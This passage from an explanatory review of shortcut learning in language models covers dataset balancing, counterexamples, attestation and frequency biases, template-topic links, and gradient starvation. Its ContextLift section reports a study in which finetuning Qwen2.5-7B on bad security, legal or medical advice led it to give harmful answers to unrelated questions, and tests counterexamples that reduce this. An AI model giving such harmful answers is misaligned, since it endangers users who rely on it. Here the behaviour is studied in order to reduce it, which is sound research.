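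Most of the gain depended on counterexamples in QQP itself, which the additional tasks had made easier to learn from. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset, lowered BERT's PAWS score to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after random removal. Leaving out HANS, whose examples might have taught BERT to rely less on word overlap, lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

### Should any single word predict the label?

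One remedy is to add or remove examples until a cue no longer predicts the label, which researchers call balancing. Gardner and colleagues take this idea furthest, with a significance test that assumes no single word should predict the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. They argue that the meaning of a text lies in how its words combine, and that negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what any one word contributes. A model that predicts from single words has learned how often people use those words in certain situations, which isn't the same as understanding the text. Gardner and colleagues accept that such correlations are useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews, and they intend their standard for data meant to teach or test language understanding.

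Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to work out what this standard requires. Each review consists of a subject, "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. A positive review uses "is" and a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise uses "isn't" and a negative one. A negative review uses "is" and a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise uses "isn't" and a positive one. Negation is uninformative when β₊ = β₋, and adjectives are uninformative when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only if β₊ and β₋ are 1/2, so reviewers would have to write "isn't terrible" as often as "is excellent".

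Suppose, more realistically, that 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones use negation. "Isn't" by itself then doesn't help predict the label. But positive adjectives appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, so if the two kinds of review are equally common, 90% of reviews with a positive adjective are positive, even without any annotator bias.

Balancing a word across labels doesn't make it irrelevant either. With β₊ = β₋ = 1/2, no single word predicts the label, yet changing "isn't" to "is" always reverses it. A word for the review's subject, such as "pizza", may be correlated with positive reviews because reviewers like pizza, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment. Eisenstein thinks efforts to remove artifacts should focus on correlations like this one, and argues that recognizing them requires knowledge of the task.

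Balancing single words may also be too weak. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) describe a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can memorize the pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this requires balancing pairs of words, then longer combinations. But if every combination is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the dataset contains no information about the labels. Gardner and colleagues mainly discuss single words, so this is an objection to extending their principle more than to the principle itself.

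Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are worth learning as defaults. Readers assume that a person who receives a gift is happy unless something suggests otherwise, and a model without such assumptions would understand less. But relying on correlations can also lead a model astray, as in one of their own examples. RoBERTa-large, finetuned on film reviews, was 99.99% confident that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" is positive. The writer could have been pleased or disappointed, and the model was probably reacting to "great" and "surprise".

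Gardner and colleagues have the better case about the word "not" in NLI. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a premise in which a differential compounds to a hefty sum and a hypothesis that "the differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but it wouldn't without "not". They call such a word necessary but not sufficient for the label, so a good model has to use it. But the overall correlation between "not" and contradiction comes at least partly from crowdworkers' habit of negating the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words aren't correlated with contradiction in text produced under more natural conditions. Balancing "not" across the labels would remove the correlation and still leave plenty of examples from which to learn negation.

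The word "excellent" is linked with positive reviews because of its meaning, so the link will probably hold on another website or for another kind of film, which makes it close to a robust feature. To balance the word, a dataset would need as many negative reviews containing "excellent" as positive ones, which few real datasets have. A model trained only on reviews that use "excellent" as praise may still misread "far from excellent". It needs enough such examples to learn the exception, which is a much weaker requirement than balance.

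### How many counterexamples are enough

In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) found that the number of counterexamples needed depends on how hard the robust feature is to detect. They trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the robust feature was the presence of the number 1, one counterexample for every 10,000 examples that fitted the shortcut was enough. When the robust feature was the same number appearing twice in a row, even as many counterexamples as examples that fitted the shortcut often weren't enough. The network stopped relying on the 2 but didn't reliably learn the right rule.

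Two kinds of counterexample matter in this experiment, the cue without its usual label and the label without its usual cue. In NLI, these would be overlap without entailment and entailment without overlap. For the hardest feature, when the network had ten or fewer examples of one kind, adding more of the other did not reduce its errors on the scarce kind. Small additions sometimes made things worse. With up to about 2,000 sequences that had the positive label but no 2, the network seemed to shift towards another shortcut, answering "positive" whenever the 2 was absent.

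Pretraining changes how easily a model can detect a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence is predicted by how easily it can be extracted from the model after pretraining and how much evidence for it the finetuning data provides. This fits the experiment by Min and colleagues, in which adding pairs equal to at most 0.3% of MNLI made BERT far more accurate on examples that contradict the overlap shortcut. It also fits the results of Tu and colleagues, who finetuned models directly on about 12,000 examples each from HANS and PAWS. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences average 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS.

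Even perfect balance doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with every case. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs from MNLI, with all labels equally common, and tested it on low-overlap pairs. It did poorly, especially on entailed ones. Overlap couldn't have predicted the label in training, so the likelier explanation is that low-overlap entailments call for knowledge that the high-overlap ones didn't teach, such as that northern Canada is cold. (Balance isn't always the best choice either: a later section covers 2026 evidence that imbalance can help deeper models.)

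People can also create counterexamples by editing existing data. Gardner and colleagues calculated, under strong independence assumptions, that such edits remove correlations between words and labels if they change the label about half the time. In edits to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the correlations disappeared from the edited examples. In edits to IMDb film reviews, the label changed every time, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals.

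Experiments on larger models suggest that shortcut learning depends on the share of examples with the cue that contradict the shortcut, rather than their share of the whole dataset. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 with public finetuning data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". The finished model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these rejections, or with added questions about true inventions, the models denied true claims less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

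Finetuning a model on bad advice in one field can teach it a more dangerous shortcut, which is to give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested counterexamples to this shortcut. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus 1,080 ordinary requests with good answers. The model then answered most unrelated questions acceptably, but not when the question followed a sentence about the user's situation in that field. Such situations had appeared in training only with bad advice.

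Mai and Kaczér then replaced half of the ordinary requests with copies of the other half. They added a sentence about a situation to some of the copies but kept the answers the same. The table gives the share of harmful answers when the test question followed a sentence from the field.

| The 540 copies | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Exact copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
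| With a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| With a sentence from the bad-advice prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating good examples didn't help, so the improvement came from the added sentences. Even everyday sentences produced most of it, which suggests that the model had partly learned a broader cue, namely that a prompt opens by describing a situation.

In a second version, only 600 of 6,000 finetuning examples contained bad advice, and Mai and Kaczér drew the added sentences from all 6,000. Harmful answers fell from 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3% to 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1%. Only 31 to 77 of the 600 copies had a sentence from a bad-advice prompt. The others had sentences from ordinary conversations, which could have produced much of the effect, so these results don't show that a few dozen counterexamples are enough.

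## Associations learned from pretraining text and instruction data

The shortcuts described so far mostly came from labelled examples of a single task. Many people now use language models without such examples, or with only a few in the prompt. These models can still take shortcuts. They learn which words, facts and phrasings tend to go together from pretraining text, and usually from instruction data, and can apply those associations to a task where they don't hold.

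*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls these shortcuts "instinctive", to distinguish them from shortcuts a model picks up from the examples in a prompt. A model may favour an answer because it is common in text. It may accept a conclusion because its training text stated it, regardless of the premise. It may link a sentence pattern to a subject area, so that a question about food gets an answer about geography because it is worded like a geography question.

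### Preferring common answers

A prompted model classifies a text by predicting the next word. When sorting film reviews, it might compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as continuations of the prompt, so the general frequency of those words can affect the result. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) found this effect in GPT-3 and called it common token bias. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the rate at which GPT-3 predicted a label name had a correlation of 0.67 with the name's frequency in Google Ngrams.

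To measure the total bias of a prompt, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which contains no opinion at all. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input:

score(y) = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". This procedure raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With one sentiment prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% was enough to reach 94% accuracy, so GPT-3 could already tell good reviews from bad ones, but its threshold for "Positive" was too low. The gains don't measure the effect of pretraining frequency alone, though,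 because the "N/A" probabilities also reflect GPT-3's tendency to repeat answers that are frequent in the prompt or close to its end.

Frequency also matters when the answer is a whole sentence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. A cipher has one right answer, however unlikely, so this should make no difference. Bayes' rule suggests why it does:

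P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor could not change the result. When decoding is uncertain, several answers remain possible, and the model tends to choose the most common one.

Task frequency has a similar effect. Song and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4 scored at least 50% on ciphers that shift letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts, and below 3% on all others. OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason, and it did much better than earlier models, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1 was still sensitive to probability in the same way.

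Unlike these studies, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changed the training text. It used profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute. Otherwise the researchers drew it at random from K possible values, so a guess based on the surname is right with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

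Wang and colleagues pretrained models of 100 million to a billion parameters on half of the profiles, then finetuned them to answer questions about people in that half and to say "I don't know" about anyone else. As the correlation ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people in the pretraining data and more often answered questions about people who weren't in it. Larger models did no better. This is good evidence that the correlation caused the errors, since only its strength varied. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of pretraining, because the finetuning questions came from the same profiles.

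Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three other existing models on factual questions. The models were more confident when the names in the question and their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is weaker evidence, because names that often appear together are also more likely to be actually related.

### Accepting a conclusion because text has stated it

"Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse doesn't hold, because a company can own another without having bought it. Both sentences are true, so a model that predicts entailment whenever the conclusion is true will get the first pair right and the reversed pair wrong.

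In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for this behaviour, which they call attestation bias. They used 1,784 pairs of short sentences, each with a premise and a hypothesis, and in half the pairs the premise entailed the hypothesis. Each prompt included four worked examples. Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown, and took "true" as a sign that the training text had stated it.

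A true hypothesis might also be entailed more often, so McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". "Entailment" is the wrong answer for almost all of the new pairs, although a manual check found that about 10% were entailments by accident. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had called true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM.

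In another test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names and things in both sentences. "India exports tons of rice" still entails "India exports rice" if "India" becomes "location X" and "rice" becomes "food Y", but the model can no longer recall the fact. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders, 66.5% with rare real names and 55.3% with common real names. LLaMA and PaLM also recognized fewer after every kind of replacement.

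McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model has read about a name, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it. A simpler possible explanation is that a random sentence about a well-known name is more likely to be recognizably false, so a model that judges the hypothesis without considering the premise would reject it more often.

The table compares pairs where the model's memory of the hypothesis supports the right answer with pairs where it supports the wrong one. A score of 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

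| Model | Memory agrees, original names | Memory disagrees, original names | Memory agrees, placeholders | Memory disagrees, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Placeholders narrowed the gap for all three models, as expected if the models had been using the names to recall facts. But GPT-3.5's gap was still 48 points, so the pairs in its second group were probably harder for other reasons too.

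One such reason may be word frequency, a cue that needs no remembered facts. Specific terms are usually rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the premise's verb phrase is rarer than the hypothesis's. With random premises and placeholders, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise's verb phrase was the rarer one as when the hypothesis's was.

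LLaMA and PaLM had received only pretraining, so instruction data can't explain their results. It is less certain that the training text contained the hypotheses, because McKenna and colleagues prompted the models instead of searching the text. A majority vote among the three models gave similar gaps, which rules out the quirks of a single model but not a shared bias toward statements that sound plausible.

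Relying on prior knowledge may not be a fault, since it is often the right basis for an answer, as when someone wants to know whether a drug works. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the evidence passages from 1,519 yes-or-no questions about biomedicine. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

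The same behaviour is a shortcut when the user wants to know what a particular text supports. McKenna and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks about a company's rulebook and gets an answer based on rules the model read elsewhere. Song and colleagues describe models that label Bill Gates the founder of Microsoft when the input sentence only describes him visiting one of its buildings. A clear instruction may not help. When McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, its false entailments fell only from 41.3% to 39.0% for hypotheses it had labelled true and from 18.8% to 17.6% for other hypotheses.

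Newer models also use cues in NLI, even when the researchers testing them do no finetuning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, MNLI pairs with every noun removed. Seven of the models answered without reasoning first, and these kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, whose writers had to fool a strong model, they kept only 14% to 29%.

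To check whether the models had memorized MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public pretraining corpus for its premises and compared the pairs whose premises they found with the rest. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and those went in both directions. They then built 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on pairs written in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on pairs written without its best-known cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without those cues.

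These models therefore apply MNLI's cues to pairs they can't have seen. It is unclear where they learned the cues. Instruction collections contain NLI datasets, but the link between "not" and contradiction could also come from ordinary text. The experiment doesn't contradict McKenna and colleagues, because having read a premise is different from knowing that a hypothesis is true. The models don't need the cues to do the task, since all eight scored at least 93% on the new pairs without cues when nothing was missing.

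Syllogisms can also set knowledge against logic. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is false. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. They measured belief bias as accuracy where logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy where the two conflict. The gap was below 2 points for the four best models and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

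The large gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, which left mostly invalid arguments in the first group and mostly valid ones in the second. By their counts, a model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, without using any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16.2% of the valid arguments, so much of its gap may come from a tendency to answer "invalid". The small gaps are more informative, because the best models were nearly perfect in both groups.

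Training can also remove the bias, at least for one kind of problem. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition on syllogisms, ranked systems by a formula that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) sets out:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect here measures how much believability influences the answers. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a system with an explicit penalty for this bias. In English, the system reached 100% accuracy with no content effect. With distracting premises and several languages, its accuracy was 89.06% and its content effect was 2.89, which lowered the score to 37.78.

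### Tying a sentence pattern to a subject area

Instruction data often reuse a few phrasings for each task, so a model can learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* tests this with a synthetic dataset. The researchers took pairs such as Paris and France from Wikipedia facts in 17 categories, grouped into places, people, organizations and creative works. They gave each category one template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, facts about countries took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

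They finetuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 21,606 of these examples and tested whether each could supply the second item of a pair. Each cell in the table shows the instruction-tuned version's accuracy, first with the category's own template and then with a template from another subject area.

| Wording of the test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
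| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Changing the template roughly halved accuracy at every size. Accuracy fell similarly in the versions without instruction tuning, from 0.91–0.94 to 0.35–0.47.

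The antonym test keeps a sentence's grammar but is meant to reverse its meaning. Accuracy barely changed, which the researchers take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But their antonym sentence for countries reads "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking detachment from something means, if anything, being connected to it, so the model may have had no reason to change its answer.

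The nonsense test counts against a purely grammatical explanation. It fills the same template with random words, as in "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to produce the answer, accuracy would have stayed high, but it fell to between 0.13 and 0.24. OLMo-2 seems to need both the familiar grammar and words that make some sense. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of its results.

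It is also unclear what the drop across subject areas means. The researchers deliberately made the wording neutral, so in training the template was the main clue to which fact about a place or person to supply. Given Catalonia in a template that had always been used to ask what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was "Spain". A person trained on the same examples might well have given the same answer.

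The design is an extreme case because it matched categories and templates one to one. It shows that OLMo-2 can learn such a link, but not how often it does so from real training data. To find out, the researchers used FlanV2, which builds instructions by inserting existing datasets into fixed templates. They rewrote its templates with synonyms and compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar combinations of template and example.

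| Model | Tweet sentiment | NLI | News summaries | Sense-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.30 | 0.78 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.64 |

Most of these drops are large, but the method would produce some drop even if the model had not linked grammar to a subject. The researchers couldn't see which combinations had occurred in training, so they counted a combination as familiar if the model got it right in the original wording. If the model gets a combination wrong in the original wording, it will usually get it wrong with synonyms too.

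The other rewordings don't settle whether the models rely on grammatical patterns. By the researchers' criteria, a model that does should still do well on familiar templates filled with antonyms or random words. On tweet sentiment, which OLMo-2-7B did see in training, it scored 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, which looks more like dependence on particular words. On news summaries with antonyms, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate for unfamiliar combinations (0.70) than for familiar ones (0.47). Some samples may also be very small, since all of Llama 4's scores for familiar combinations on tweet sentiment are multiples of one sixth.

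Tülu 3 denied true claims about inventors, and changing the training examples changed this behaviour, which makes it a clearer naturally occurring example. There is little other evidence, and Song and colleagues note that few studies have examined shortcuts from instruction tuning.

Evidence from newer models comes mostly from famous riddles and puzzles, whose form can prompt the wrong kind of answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles with plain questions phrased like riddles. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the plain questions. Some of that gap comes from memorization, since the models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and models that recalled more riddles also solved more.

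*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests more directly whether models fail because of a puzzle's wording or its difficulty. The researchers altered well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial, and models often failed them. They then rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, and every model did better. The models could solve the easy problems, but wording that resembled the famous puzzles led them to wrong answers.

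## Why gradient descent learns the easier feature first

A shortcut can survive training because counterexamples are scarce. The usual explanation for why a model learns the shortcut before the robust feature is simplicity bias, which arises from gradient descent. Gradient descent, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, changes the parameters at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. An easily extracted feature lowers the loss soonest, so the model learns it first.

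Once the easy feature gives the right answer on most examples, those examples have little loss left and barely influence later updates, so the model may learn the robust feature slowly or not at all. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, originally for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

### Predictiveness and availability

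A feature's predictiveness is how often it indicates the right label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. In natural language inference (NLI), information about who did what to whom is more predictive than word overlap, but word overlap is probably more available.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how predictive and how available a feature was separately. They generated examples from two hidden numbers, each of which indicated the right label with a chosen probability. They multiplied each number by a chosen scale and spread it over a 100-dimensional input. A larger scale made a feature more available without making it more predictive. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since even that classifier makes some use of a shortcut.

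When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Similarly, an image network given pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square could rely more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive of the label.

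Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is how far its average for each label is from zero before scaling. A feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that does so 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is about 24% larger. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth-order term, so the rule shows which feature the network favors but not by how much.

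A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as this correlation increased.

### A model with two features

A small logistic regression shows both effects. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The shortcut feature s equals y in a fraction p of the examples and −y in the rest. The robust feature r = 0.2y always has the same sign as the label but is a fifth as large as s. The model assigns probability σ(w_s·s + w_r·r) to the label +1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and both weights start at zero.

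An example's margin is y(w_s·s + w_r·r), which is positive when the model is right. It equals m₁ = 0.2w_r + w_s when the shortcut agrees with the label and m₂ = 0.2w_r − w_s when it doesn't. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

g_s = p·σ(−m₁) − (1 − p)·σ(−m₂)

g_r = 0.2·[p·σ(−m₁) + (1 − p)·σ(−m₂)]

The terms σ(−m₁) and σ(−m₂) are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label. Both are 1/2 at the start, so when p is 0.9 the gradients are 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the robust feature. The model also multiplies w_r by 0.2 when it computes its output, so the shortcut's contribution to the output grows 20 times as fast as the robust feature's at first.

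Suppose that only the shortcut weight changes, until g_s reaches zero at w_s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is ln 9 or about 2.2. The model then gives the wrong label a probability of 10% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 90% on the counterexamples. The robust gradient is 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.036, or 36% of its starting value. In general, the robust gradient falls to 4p(1 − p) of its starting value.

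| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gradient of the shortcut | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Starting gradient of the robust feature | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut weight once it settles alone | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Robust gradient at that point | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Share of its starting value | 36% | 4% |
| Steps until the model gets the counterexamples right | about 250 | about 4,000 |

In the last row, both weights change from the start, with a step size of 1. When counterexamples fall from 10% to 1% of the data, the model takes about 16 times as long to get them right.

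The examples that fit the shortcut cause the starvation. When p is 0.9, each one's contribution to the robust gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.02, while each counterexample's rises from 0.1 to 0.18. The counterexamples therefore supply half of the remaining robust gradient, though they are only a tenth of the data. This may be why Tu and colleagues could lower BERT's score on PAWS by removing only 228 counterexamples.

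With unlimited training, this model stops depending on the shortcut. Raising w_r always lowers the loss, so w_r keeps growing, while w_s settles near 1.1. The shortcut's share of the output shrinks towards zero, and the model gets every example right. Starvation here only delays learning the other feature, but the delay matters because real training runs for a limited time. BERT's accuracy on HANS likewise kept rising for several epochs after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

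Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias. Their proof concerns the function that a network fits in the end, so it doesn't contradict the slow start here. The table describes how long the network takes to reach that function.

### Networks that ignore the harder feature

In some experiments, networks don't learn the harder feature as well as the easier one, even later in training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts a feature as simpler if the boundary separating the labels needs fewer straight pieces. The researchers gave networks 50 numbers per example. For one of the numbers, a single threshold separated the labels. For each of the other 49, the labels alternated across five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough for perfect accuracy.

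Shah and colleagues then shuffled features among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex ones did not change it. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

The networks still used only the simple feature when it was right just 95% of the time and the complex ones, now with seven bands, were always right. They scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was 98% to 99.9%, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions.

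In an image version, each picture showed a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicle images alone.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, so researchers use artificial datasets like these, in which they can define features easily. It isn't obvious, for example, how many straight pieces a rule about word overlap would need.

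None of Shah and colleagues' networks was a transformer, the architecture of BERT and nearly all later language models. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers on strings of bits. Each feature was the parity of a hidden subset of the bits (whether it had an odd or even number of ones), and features with larger subsets were harder to learn. Five features with small subsets each matched the label 60% of the time, and one with a larger subset always matched it.

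With 8,000 training examples, the transformer fitted the data almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect feature once that feature was 10 bits long, or 14 bits if the other features had only two bits each. Training on a stream of new examples, which rules out memorization, often made the transformer worse but improved a plain fully connected network. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with different settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

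Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave starvation an exact definition. They approximate a wide network by a linear function of its parameters and divide what it learns into features, each with a strength s. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j. In other words, strengthening one feature weakens the response to another. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a stronger feature does this to a weaker one when their learning is coupled. (Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" mixes predictiveness with availability.) The proof includes a penalty on large weights, which the two-feature model above lacks. Such a penalty keeps the robust weight from growing forever, so starvation can still affect the fully trained network.

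Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. With ordinary training, the network scored 23.7% on the test images. Adding a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling, raised the score to 68.4%.

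This is weak evidence of starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, and even an ideal learner would have given more weight to colour. Every method was also tuned on the test conditions.

The experiment with celebrity photographs is more convincing, because the label was hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 40% with ordinary training and 83% with spectral decoupling.

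### When longer training keeps the shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that even a linear model with no penalty on its weights can keep relying on a shortcut. Their training data had a robust feature that always matched the label and a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time and had ten times the scale. Each example also contained 298 random numbers. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 epochs.

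Gradient descent learns the easier feature first because cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, even after a linear model gets every training example right. The model can then keep lowering the loss by making its weights larger, so only their relative sizes matter in the long run. These approach the relative sizes in the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

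If the shortcut has ten times the scale of the robust feature, it needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce a margin of 1, which adds 0.01 to the sum of squared weights. The robust feature needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. The shortcut leaves the counterexamples with a margin of −1, but the model can correct them using the random inputs. Each counterexample has its own random pattern, and small weights that match the pattern raise its margin in proportion to the number of random inputs, while changing the margins of other examples only in proportion to the square root of that number. Using the shortcut for most examples and memorizing the rest can therefore give the smallest sum of squared weights.

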